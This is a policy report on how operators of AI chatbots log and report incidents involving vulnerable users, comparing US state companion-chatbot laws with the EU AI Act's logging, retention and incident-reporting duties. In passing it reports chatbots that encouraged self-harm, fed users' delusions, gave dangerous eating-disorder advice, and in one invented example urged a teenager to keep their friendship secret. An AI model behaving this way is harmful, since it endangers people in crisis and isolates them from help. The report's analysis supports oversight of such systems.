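# Incident logging requirements for AI systems in sensitive human interactions

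## What is an incident log, and why keep one for conversations with vulnerable people?

An incident log is a record of events in which a system caused harm or could have caused it. Aviation, medicine and heavy industry use such records to find out why accidents happen. The practice is new for AI systems. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or "series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Injury to a person's health is first on its list of harms. The paper calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. Safety engineers use the term "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not.

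This report covers incidents in conversations between an AI system and a vulnerable user, meaning a person at raised risk of harm from the exchange because of age, illness, crisis or dependence. The operator is the company or body that makes the system available, whether or not it built the underlying model. Much of what anyone can later learn about such a conversation depends on what the operator chose to record.

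### Four kinds of record

People use the word "log" for several things. Suppose a man of thirty-four opens a general-purpose chatbot at midnight to ask about his debts. At 1:12 he writes that his family would be better off without him. Software that scores each message for signs of suicidal thinking gives this one 0.91. This is above the operator's alarm threshold of 0.80, so the system interrupts its advice and shows him a crisis line number. He closes the app two minutes later.

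The transcript is the full text of that conversation, both his words and the chatbot's. The event log consists of automatic, time-stamped entries about what the system did: the model version, the score, the second at which the crisis number appeared, and that he did not tap it. It need not contain anything he wrote. The next morning, a member of staff reviews the case and opens an incident record, a file that draws on the transcript and the event log and adds her own judgement. She looks further back and finds a similar remark from nine days earlier, which scored 0.74 and triggered nothing. Some months later, the operator sends a regulator its incident report, which might be two pages on this case or might include him only in a yearly total.

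In this example, the score above 0.80 is an escalation trigger, which is the statement, score or rule that makes a system switch from normal operation to a crisis response. The crisis-line message is a referral notification. If the man had reached a counsellor, that would have been a handoff, in which the AI system passes a user to a person or service. The reviewer has to enter the handoff outcome as "unknown".

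Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, similarly distinguish what an operator keeps from what it reports. Their "activity log" covers all of a system's inputs and outputs, with timestamps and version identifiers, so it includes both the transcript and the event log. They propose that operators store the full log but include only redacted or non-sensitive parts in a report. They wrote about agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases, but the distinction also applies to a chatbot that only talks.

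A transcript is a poor substitute for an event log, and the reverse is also true. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, but they could not work out which model nine of those people had been using. An event log would have recorded the model in one line. But nobody could judge from the event log alone whether the man with the debts meant what he wrote.

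### Where these conversations happen

Many of these conversations happen on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which their makers did not design as therapy. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy summary, reports that 24% of US adults in a representative sample of 2,000 had used language models for mental health purposes. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, draws on more than a year of research at the institute Data & Society. Participants in that research turned to these systems when they were alone, knowing that no human was on the other end.

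Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika offer a persona to befriend or romance. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report that Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, and they describe character platforms as popular with teenagers and built to agree with the user. Companies promote other apps, such as Wysa and Ash, for mental health. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder as of May 2026.

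In the remaining group, AI sorts people for human helpers. The Social Science Research Council describes crisis-line software that scans for words suggesting high risk, so that the most urgent cases reach a counsellor first, and the Meadows Mental Health Policy Institute (2026) describes clinics where an AI system flags urgent patients for immediate review. *When AI Listens First* (2026) models a helpline on which a language model is the first contact and offers emotional support as well as triage. Emergency dispatchers have been more careful. Norcross (2026) reported in *Have a non-emergency?* that an Oregon centre that takes around 500,000 calls a year was testing an AI assistant in April 2026, but only on its non-emergency lines. San Diego County also keeps trained people answering emergency calls, according to Government Technology. But callers in crisis do not always pick the right number,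 so a non-emergency line needs triggers and records too.

The setting limits what an operator can know. On a helpline, the counsellor who takes the call can note how it ended, but the operator of a general chatbot displays a phone number and learns nothing more unless it has built a way to do so.

### What the records are for

The most urgent use of a log is to help the person during the conversation. In the invented case, the only such help was a score and a phone number. Moore and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since many of their participants had repeated crises while messaging a chatbot. They suggest exploring an alternative in which crisis responders read flagged chats and join the conversation themselves, which would require giving them the transcript immediately.

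Records also let operators and researchers learn from failures. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, took down its chatbot Tessa after it gave users dangerous advice. In a statement carried by the television station WKBW, NEDA said that the company hosting Tessa had changed how the program ran, without the knowledge of NEDA or the researchers who wrote its script, so that it no longer kept to that script. A dated record of versions, open to all three parties, would have exposed the change. Records of cases in which nobody came to harm are useful too. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on "uncertain, borderline events" with independent researchers because those cases may hold the early warning signs. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find no widely adopted system for collecting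 near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

Regulators want different information. Some US states already require chatbot operators to keep or report certain facts. Oduro proposes that they also require audit trails of the risks a system detected and how it responded, along with aggregate figures for state attorneys general on how often crisis triggers fired, how often they were wrong, and how long handoffs took. Enforcement has begun without a standard set of such figures. Eight states are suing OpenAI, in part over how ChatGPT responds to vulnerable people, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026). How to design a reporting system is also an open question. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine systems from safety-critical industries and finds that they differ in their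 policy goal, who reports, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

Finally, people who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative need evidence. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought the best-known suit. Others have followed, including a mother's suit covered in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) and three that Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced in October. Sometimes families find the transcripts themselves. The AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users*, which summarizes press accounts, reports that Sophie Rottenberg's family discovered after her death that she had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. A family in that position has the transcript but not the risk scores, thresholds or model version, which stay with the operator.

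One record cannot serve all of these purposes well. Live help requires a way to reach the person, but the operator could delete those contact details by the next day. Researchers need many cases with their context, but not names. A regulator mostly needs counts defined the same way at every company. A claimant needs one named person's complete, unaltered transcript, perhaps years later. If an operator removes names and deletes all text after a month, it can still meet the regulator's needs and partly meet the researchers', but the claimant gets almost nothing. If it keeps everything for possible claimants, it stores sensitive disclosures from people who mostly will never sue.

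Sidhu and colleagues recommend pseudonymising records, which means replacing direct identifiers with a code that a separately held key can reverse, but they point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. Free text is a particular problem, since the man with the debts may well have mentioned his employer and his children's names. Sidhu and colleagues want monitoring data detailed enough to trace how an incident came about, but they also want operators to process as little sensitive data as possible, and they concede that each aim limits the other.

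### Why a conversation is harder to log than a fault

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre publishes advice on what to log when a language model is involved in a security incident. Its examples include a compromised plugin and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model reads. Such faults usually have a component at fault and a moment when things went wrong, but a harmful conversation may have neither.

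Harm can build over weeks. The 19 people whom Moore and colleagues studied had 4,761 conversations in total, an average of about 250 each, and the median conversation was 14 messages long. An operator that opens a new file for every conversation would split the record of one person's slide into delusion across hundreds of short files, few of them alarming on their own. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The OECD's phrase "series of events" covers slow harm, but the reviewer cannot tell from it whether her incident started at 1:12 that night or nine days before.

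The cause of an incident is usually in dispute. Moore and colleagues found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average, but they are clear that this is a correlation. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people already deep in the relationship may have drawn out the affection. Psychiatrists also disagree on whether "AI psychosis" is a distinct condition. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) argues against waiting for the dispute to be settled, and proposes adapting the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's channel for reporting suspected side effects of medicines. A doctor can file a Yellow Card without proving that the drug caused the reaction, and an incident record could likewise describe what happened without settling the cause. Incident records would still give a lopsided picture, because they leave out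 the people whom a conversation steadied. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis has to weigh harm avoided against harm done.

Harm of this kind also goes unnoticed because nothing crashes. Even for ordinary production failures in generative AI cloud services, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Someone experiencing a delusion is unlikely to file a complaint about it. Public incident databases, which depend heavily on news stories, capture very little of this harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm. After removing duplicates and composite stories, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Extrapolating from OpenAI's figures to the whole industry, they roughly estimate that chatbots encourage thoughts of self-harm, or fail to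 discourage them, in millions of conversations a year. They conclude that some harms are too diffuse or too private for incident reporting to capture, and that only surveys and the companies' own data can fill the gap.

The record is also more intimate than a crash log. Oduro's colleagues heard chatbots described as private emotional rooms, where people voice shame or grief they cannot take elsewhere. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from every chat log before analysing it and will not release the logs in full.

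### How much to keep

Ezell and colleagues recommend that operators store complete logs by default for an initial period, and for longer where an incident is under investigation or the setting makes serious harm more likely. They reason that an investigator needs the relevant inputs and outputs to test an explanation, and nobody can tell at the time which ones will be relevant. An operator cannot recover a transcript after deleting it. They point to Anthropic as a model. In 2025 it kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Keeping logs for 30 days would have preserved the man's earlier remark, but not the beginning of a spiral that ran for three months.

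On the other side, *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), a study of people who use general chatbots for mental health, concludes that short-term or ephemeral storage should be the default. People say these things to a chatbot partly because they think the conversation is private. If the man knows that a certain sentence will create a record about him, he may not write it, and then the system won't show him the crisis number. Records also accumulate on people who were never in danger. When Moore and colleagues checked the 133 messages that their software had marked as violent thoughts, they threw out 51. A stored transcript can also leak, or reach a court or a hostile relative, even if the operator kept it with good intentions.

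Privacy worries mostly concern the transcript, while much of what regulators and engineers need is in the event log, so a compromise is possible. In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health*, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo, also of Data & Society, ask for audit trails showing when a system detected risk, what it attempted and where the attempt failed. They also want personal data minimised and deleted by default, unless the user chooses otherwise. An operator could do both by keeping event logs for years and transcripts for weeks.

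This seems workable for oversight and for a fair amount of learning, but it helps least with the cases the system missed. The log would keep the man's score of 0.74, which was below the threshold, but no reviewer could check what he had said. Leaving the choice to the user also assumes that the user is well enough to make it and still alive when the question comes up. Sophie Rottenberg's family could read her conversations because the text still existed. Deletion by default would probably have left them nothing to find, though some people who confide in a chatbot would prefer that.

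## What do US state laws require chatbot operators to record?

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm and referring that user to a crisis service. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to change how chatbots behave, and the duties to keep records are scattered across annual reporting requirements, audit provisions and one short section on evidence.

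A duty to count requires the operator to total how often something happened, such as how often its chatbot displayed a crisis line number. A duty to preserve requires it to keep the text of particular conversations, and a duty to document requires it to write down its plans, tests and reasons. In the case of the man who wrote about his debts at midnight, the operator would add one to a yearly total under a duty to count and keep his transcript under a duty to preserve. Under a duty to document, it might explain why it set its threshold at 0.80 and whether it ever tested a lower one, but it could document its protocol thoroughly without keeping any record of him.

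The table compares five laws from the four states whose duties this section follows most closely.

| Law | Count | Preserve | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (in force) | Referral notifications per calendar year, reported to a state office from 1 July 2027 | No duty | Crisis protocol, published online |
| California SB 1119 (children only; main duties from 1 July 2027) | No duty | Conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it, for at least three years after certain events | Risk assessment, safety measures, crisis protocol, audit papers |
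| Colorado HB26-1263 (from 1 January 2027) | Referral notifications, reported to the attorney general from 1 July 2027; proposed rules add total conversations and accuracy | No duty | Protocols; proposed rules add how the operator tests them |
| Oregon SB 1546 (from 2027) | Referrals per calendar year, posted online by 31 December | No duty | Crisis protocol, published online |
| Washington HB 2225 (from 2027) | Referrals, posted online | No duty | Crisis protocol |

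### Which chatbots the laws cover

Whether a state requires any record of the man's conversation depends first on how its law defines the product. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users arguably fits this definition, even if nobody markets it as a companion.

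Oregon's definition is narrower. *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition joins these features with "and", so a chatbot that only answers what people ask it may fall outside the law.

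Colorado's definition is much wider. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), describes a publicly accessible system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". Tobey and colleagues found similarly broad wording in Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. The same conversation could therefore count toward an operator's total in Colorado but not in Oregon.

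Colorado has exemptions too. The version the House passed in April, Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), exempted chatbots that health-care organisations and their contractors use for services under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Under that wording, the operator of a clinic's triage assistant would not have to report to the attorney general, although the people using it may be at higher risk than most.

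### Counting referrals

California's SB 243 set the pattern for requiring operators to count referrals. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notifications they issued in the preceding calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and for stopping the chatbot from producing responses about it. The office posts data from the reports online. Because the first report covers 2026, operators should have been counting since January 2026. An operator that didn't log its referrals can reconstruct the total only if it still has the transcripts.

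Earlier drafts of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide. The final act requires neither figure. It still tells operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", even though the report includes no such measurement. The phrase is probably left over from the drafts.

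The report counts only the operator's own actions, so an operator whose system misses most people in crisis will report a reassuringly low number. The act also doesn't define what counts as one notification. If a user writes three alarming messages and the crisis number appears after each, one operator might report three notifications and another might report one. Operators can't add context, such as the total number of conversations, because the report may contain "only the information listed" in the act.

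It is also unclear who would enforce the requirement to report this count. SB 243 contains no penalty for a missing or false report. It lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user whom a chatbot failed to refer could sue under that provision, but it is hard to see how an unfiled report injures anybody. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices. Oregon's act has the same weakness, with a similar right to sue and the same $1,000 minimum.

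Oregon and Washington kept the count from California's model but require operators to publish it instead of reporting it to a state agency. An amended text from the Oregon Legislative Assembly shows that an earlier draft would have sent the report to the state's health authority. The final act requires each operator to post it on a public website. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, a law firm's summary, describes the same change in Washington. Anyone can read a public posting without waiting for an agency to release it, but Oregon's act doesn't assign any agency to collect the figures or check that operators have posted them.

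Hawaii's law also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, according to Tobey and colleagues, and is the only one of the twelve with no exception for business chatbots. New York's companion law requires a detection protocol but no annual count.

### Colorado's attempt at a better count

Colorado's act requires operators to report the same number as California's, and it also lets the attorney general require additional metrics to show whether the safeguards work. The act gives no details and doesn't require the attorney general to write rules on chatbots, but the office decided to do so to clarify what the report must contain, as it explains in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

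The resulting draft of 11 August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would require much more information than California or Oregon does. Operators would have to report which of five size bands they fall into, based on monthly users, and the total number of conversations in the period. The total would make it possible to distinguish ten thousand referrals in a million conversations from ten thousand in a billion.

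Operators would also have to report accuracy, meaning the share of referrals that followed messages in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts or showed a risk of self-harm. They would have to determine this with an evidence-based method, and the draft's examples are mostly clinical screening tools designed for questioning patients. Someone would have to judge what the user wrote, at least in a sample of cases, so the operator would need to either keep some text until a reviewer reads it or make the judgement immediately and keep the result. A company that deletes transcripts within days could still comply if it made these judgements before deleting them.

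The accuracy figure excludes people whom the system missed. The man's earlier remark, which scored 0.74 and triggered no response, would be counted only in the total number of conversations. For such cases, the draft requires operators to describe how they identify and measure failures, including failures to detect, and to report their reliability metrics over time. Operators choose those metrics, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

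Much of the draft concerns the written protocol. The department suggests that operators describe, among other things:

- the thresholds at which a case goes to human review;
- the criteria for involving emergency services;
- how the system treats ambiguous remarks and risk that builds up over repeated conversations;
- any circumstances in which the system detects risk but neither offers a crisis resource nor involves a person.

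These questions are useful because a regulator with the answers could interpret a referral count much better. But they are examples of what a description "could include". The act also protects trade secrets, and an operator might well argue that its exact threshold is one.

The department could also request the records or source materials behind any part of the report, and the operator would have 30 days to produce them. This is the closest thing to a general record-keeping rule in the draft's section on annual reports, but it sets no retention period. A company that had deleted the relevant entries on its ordinary schedule would have little to hand over.

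Another part of Colorado's law may do more to make operators keep event logs. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a further response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. An operator can't tell that a sign is repeated unless it has kept some record of the earlier one. Colorado's draft defines repeated indicators as those that recur throughout a user's interactions with the service, so an operator that keeps no record between conversations would struggle to comply. It would need to keep at least a dated flag linked to the account. Oregon's looser wording requires additional intervention for a user who "continues to express" suicidal thoughts after a referral, which a system could perhaps satisfy within a single conversation.

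None of these rules was final when the comment period closed on 26 October 2026. The department had issued a revised draft on 6 October, and at the hearing on 26 October business groups pressed for changes and more time, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations. The revised draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027. The department offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objects that this offer doesn't bind it later. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations wanted stronger rules.

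Crenshaw has a point about the timetable, because a company can't report a reliable accuracy figure for January if it learns how to calculate one in late December. The August draft also mistakenly called for a report by 1 July 2027 covering all of calendar year 2027, when half the year would remain. If the rules are delayed, operators must still file the report the act requires, which includes only the number of referrals and a description of their protocols.

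### Preserving a child's conversations

Of the five laws, only California's SB 1119 requires operators to keep conversations. The governor approved it on 10 September 2026 under the name Adam's Law. Section 21812.5 contains the requirement, which begins on 1 July 2027 and covers users under 18 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

Two kinds of event trigger the duty to preserve. One arises under the act's crisis protocol. When an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this would put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. The duty to preserve applies if the operator "has provided notice" under this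 provision.

Only the parental option involves a notice, so the section, read literally, doesn't require an operator to preserve anything when it responds to an imminent threat with a helpline button alone. The button is the only option for a child with no linked parent account, so the present wording gives these more isolated children weaker protection. A court might read the section more broadly, since nothing suggests that legislators wanted less evidence about them.

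The other event is that the operator knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on" the child's conversations with the chatbot. "Based on" has two plausible meanings. It may mean that the operator must have learned of the harm from the conversations, in which case a letter from the parents or a news report might not count. It may instead mean that the conversations must have led to the harm, in which case the operator would have to decide whether they caused it before knowing whether to keep the evidence. Neither reading suits the usual case, in which the company learns of the harm weeks after the child stops writing.

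As soon as practicable after either event, the operator must notify a parent if it has not already done so and notification is practicable, and must preserve any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm. It must keep these records "in a usable and exportable form" for at least three years. The act doesn't define "usable and exportable", but the phrase presumably rules out a backup that only the operator's engineers could read.

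The duty doesn't extend to earlier conversations that contain no sign of self-harm. Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks to a companion chatbot for four months. For the first three months, it encourages her to keep the friendship secret, and she gradually stops seeing her friends. In the fourth, she mentions hurting herself in two conversations. The operator must keep those two but may delete the conversations from the earlier months, even though they might best explain how she came to be in danger. The section also doesn't mention risk scores, thresholds or model versions, so an operator could keep the text of both conversations but delete the records of how its system rated them.

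The section also doesn't require an operator to keep transcripts before one of the events occurs. If an operator normally deletes conversations after 30 days and learns of a child's death six weeks later, the child's last conversations will already be gone. A company that wanted to limit what it held could shorten its normal deletion period without violating the section.

The act bars an operator from deleting a child's account while it is associated with a record that the operator is preserving under this section or the rules of civil procedure. This stops a company from keeping a transcript but destroying the link to the person who wrote it. It also means that a child who recovers can't have the account deleted for at least three years, which is hard to reconcile with the deletion rights in privacy law. Parents keep any existing right under California's privacy law to request the child's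 personal information, but the section creates no new right to a copy.

A public prosecutor can enforce the duty by seeking up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of the act and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue, but only over the crisis protocol, the default settings and the other safeguards in the first five paragraphs of section 21812(d). Those don't include section 21812.5, so a family has no claim under this act if the operator destroyed the conversation that would prove the crisis protocol failed.

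The act doesn't remove duties under other laws, including the ordinary rules on evidence in litigation, so the family still has some recourse. But a maximum penalty of $15,000 gives a large company little reason to keep a damaging transcript when it expects a claim over a child's death.

The definition of an operator narrows the duty further. For most of the act, including this section, an operator is only a company that allows children to use the chatbot after determining users' ages. If a company bans children and one gets past its age check, the company seems to have no duty to preserve that child's conversations. The act also lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user the main protections for children, but the preservation section isn't among those protections. The section doesn't cover adults in either case, so no operator would have to keep the 34-year-old man's transcript,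 whatever he had written.

### Documenting the safeguards

SB 1119 requires much more documentation. From 1 July 2027, an operator must complete a written risk assessment before it offers Californians a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluations for physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, among other harms, and describe the methods used. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify not running its own tests. Operators must also take measures to reduce the risks they found, and document those measures.

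Operators that admit children must also have a documented crisis protocol and publish a high-level description of it. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, they must test with children and parents whether people can find and use the safety controls, and record their design decisions.

These documents could be useful after an incident. If an operator's own assessment had found that its chatbot grew less cautious in long conversations, an investigator could ask what the operator did about it. A court or regulator could also compare the written protocol with how a particular child was treated, if a record of that treatment survived. But operators write the assessment before launch, and they don't have to add what they learn from real cases until they substantially modify the product.

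The act's longest retention period is in its audit provisions. An independent auditor must examine each chatbot, or each set of comparable ones, by 1 January 2029 or before its first public release, whichever is later, and every two years after that. The auditor gets access to all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The operator must keep that documentation and an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as the chatbot is deployed plus five years.

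SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, 21814. One applies if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027, and the other if it doesn't. They differ mainly in how much they specify about the auditor. The version that applies without AB 1405 includes rules on independence and competence and requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury. Both versions set the same retention period, so record-keeping doesn't depend on which one applies.

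It is less clear whether the documentation includes records of individual incidents. The auditor has to report whether the operator "established and adhered to" its policies. Nobody can judge adherence from a policy document alone, so a competent auditor would want to see a sample of real escalations, with the time of each alert and the response. If auditors insist on this, the audit section could become the strongest logging requirement in any of these laws, because operators would have to keep event logs for years to pass. If auditors accept a description of the system and some test results, operators will keep only those. The act supports either approach, and professional practice will probably determine which one auditors use.

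Until 2032, the audit section doesn't apply to companies with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous calendar year. The makers of the largest general-purpose chatbots will be above that threshold, but the operator of a small companion app popular with teenagers could be well below it. That operator would still have to write the risk assessment and the protocol, but wouldn't have to have them audited or keep documents for five years after deployment ends.

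The attorney general does not routinely see most of this material. The operator sends the attorney general a summary within 30 business days of receiving an audit and posts a shorter one online within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause, but the act keeps it confidential.

AB 1988, another California bill in the 2026 session, included a provision for a human moderator to give written reasons for decisions about individual users. Those reasons would be closer to an incident record than anything in SB 1119, because they would explain one person's decision about one conversation. In the invented case, the staff member who reviewed the man's conversation the next morning would have had to write down why she closed the file or took it further.

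### What the laws leave out

None of the five laws in the table expressly requires operators to log each escalation with its trigger, score, threshold, model version and time. Operators need some of these details to produce a count or satisfy an auditor, but they can choose which to keep and in what form.

The required records also omit the outcome of a handoff to a crisis line. California's count goes up by one each time the crisis number appears on the screen, whether or not the user calls it. Even SB 1119, which provides for a direct connection to a helpline, doesn't require operators to record whether the child used it or whether anyone answered.

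An operator does not have to tell a regulator about a particular death or serious injury, although SB 1119 requires it to notify a parent. The act also requires a channel through which third parties can report incidents to the operator, but sets no rules for logging or answering those reports. By 1 January 2028 the attorney general must open a separate channel for consumer complaints. Both channels depend on a member of the public noticing the harm and knowing where to report it. The operator may have had a warning in its own logs, but it does not have to disclose this until somebody asks.

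Near misses are also poorly covered. Colorado's August draft defines an "alert" as any instance in which an operator becomes aware of a potential violation, through a complaint or its own detection. A count of alerts would have been a reasonable start on tracking near misses, but the draft's section on annual reports doesn't include one.

Yet the same draft would require more detailed reporting on sexual content shown to minors. Operators would report how many outside complaints they received, how many proved true, how many cases they found themselves, and the average and median time they took to resolve a complaint. For suicide and self-harm, they would report referrals, total conversations and accuracy. The act already allows the attorney general to ask for additional metrics on the suicide protocols, so Colorado could require similar detail for them without new legislation.

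## What do the European Union's rules require?

Unlike the American laws, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to build automatic logging into certain AI systems, keep the logs, and report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator within days. These requirements apply only to systems that count as "high-risk" under the act, and most companion apps and general chatbots probably don't. It seems that no company has to comply before December 2027.

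### From log to report

The act divides these duties between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, includes the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An operator can be a provider, a deployer or both. A company that sells a companion app is its provider even if it rents the underlying model. A charity that runs a helpline with bought software is a deployer.

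Suppose a company sells software that ranks text messages to an emergency number by urgency and isn't a medical device. The software gives low priority to a message from a woman who says she wants to die. The call-taker reaches the message two hours late, and by then the woman has died.

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that the provider and the deployer need for monitoring. Here they would surely include the ranking, the time and the software version. But the article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Providers of other high-risk systems decide for themselves which events are relevant,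 and the article does not expressly require the log to contain what the woman wrote.

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, was in public draft in 2025. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. But a standard written for every kind of AI system is unlikely to mention crisis thresholds or handoff outcomes, so providers of triage software would still have to decide on those themselves.

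Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would cover a delusion that develops over three months, but it is much shorter than the three years California requires for some children's conversations. The requirement applies to event logs, not transcripts. It also covers only the logs that a provider or deployer controls, so if the ranking software runs on the emergency service's own servers, its maker may hold no logs.

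Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor how the system performs after sale. Monitoring can reveal patterns that a single incident would not. For example, the same late reply in five cities could suggest a fault. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and is usually called the Digital Omnibus, dropped the planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Each provider can therefore choose how to record near misses, and doesn't have to report them, because the reporting duty begins only with serious harm.

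In the woman's case, the emergency service must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, says a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer.

The provider reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the deadlines:

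- After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause, and within 10 days of learning of the incident.
- For other serious harm to health, the limit is 15 days.
- For serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for widespread infringements of EU law, it is two days.

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

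The provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists changing log files, overwriting data and disabling monitoring tools among the things to consider. In effect, the provider has to preserve its evidence from the day of the incident. However, the draft concerns changes that a provider makes to its system, and it is unclear whether letting routine deletion continue would count as one.

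### When the duties start

The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Those sections contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. The amendments did not change the date for Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. This explains why sources disagree. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2027 and 2028 for logging but August 2026 for incident reports.

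| Duty | Date in the text | Earliest practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and retention (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products | The same |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 | The same dates as for logging |
| Incident reports on the largest general-purpose models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | The same |

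On paper, Article 73 has applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which decides which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. The amended Article 111 also suggests that providers do not have to comply yet. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new starting date from all of the act's high-risk duties, not just those in the postponed chapter, unless their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers every high-risk system on sale today. The September 2027 deadline for guidance on monitoring would also make little sense if providers already had to comply.

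Nobody probably has to file an Article 73 report yet. This is an inference from the text, and a court could disagree, but it is hard to identify a company that has this duty today.

The exemption for older systems could last for years for products that rarely change. It will probably be shorter for chatbots, since replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. An emergency service that bought its ranking software in 2026 and never updated it would come under the rules on that date.

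### Is a companion or general chatbot high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Both routes depend largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines through its advertising and sales material as well as its instructions.

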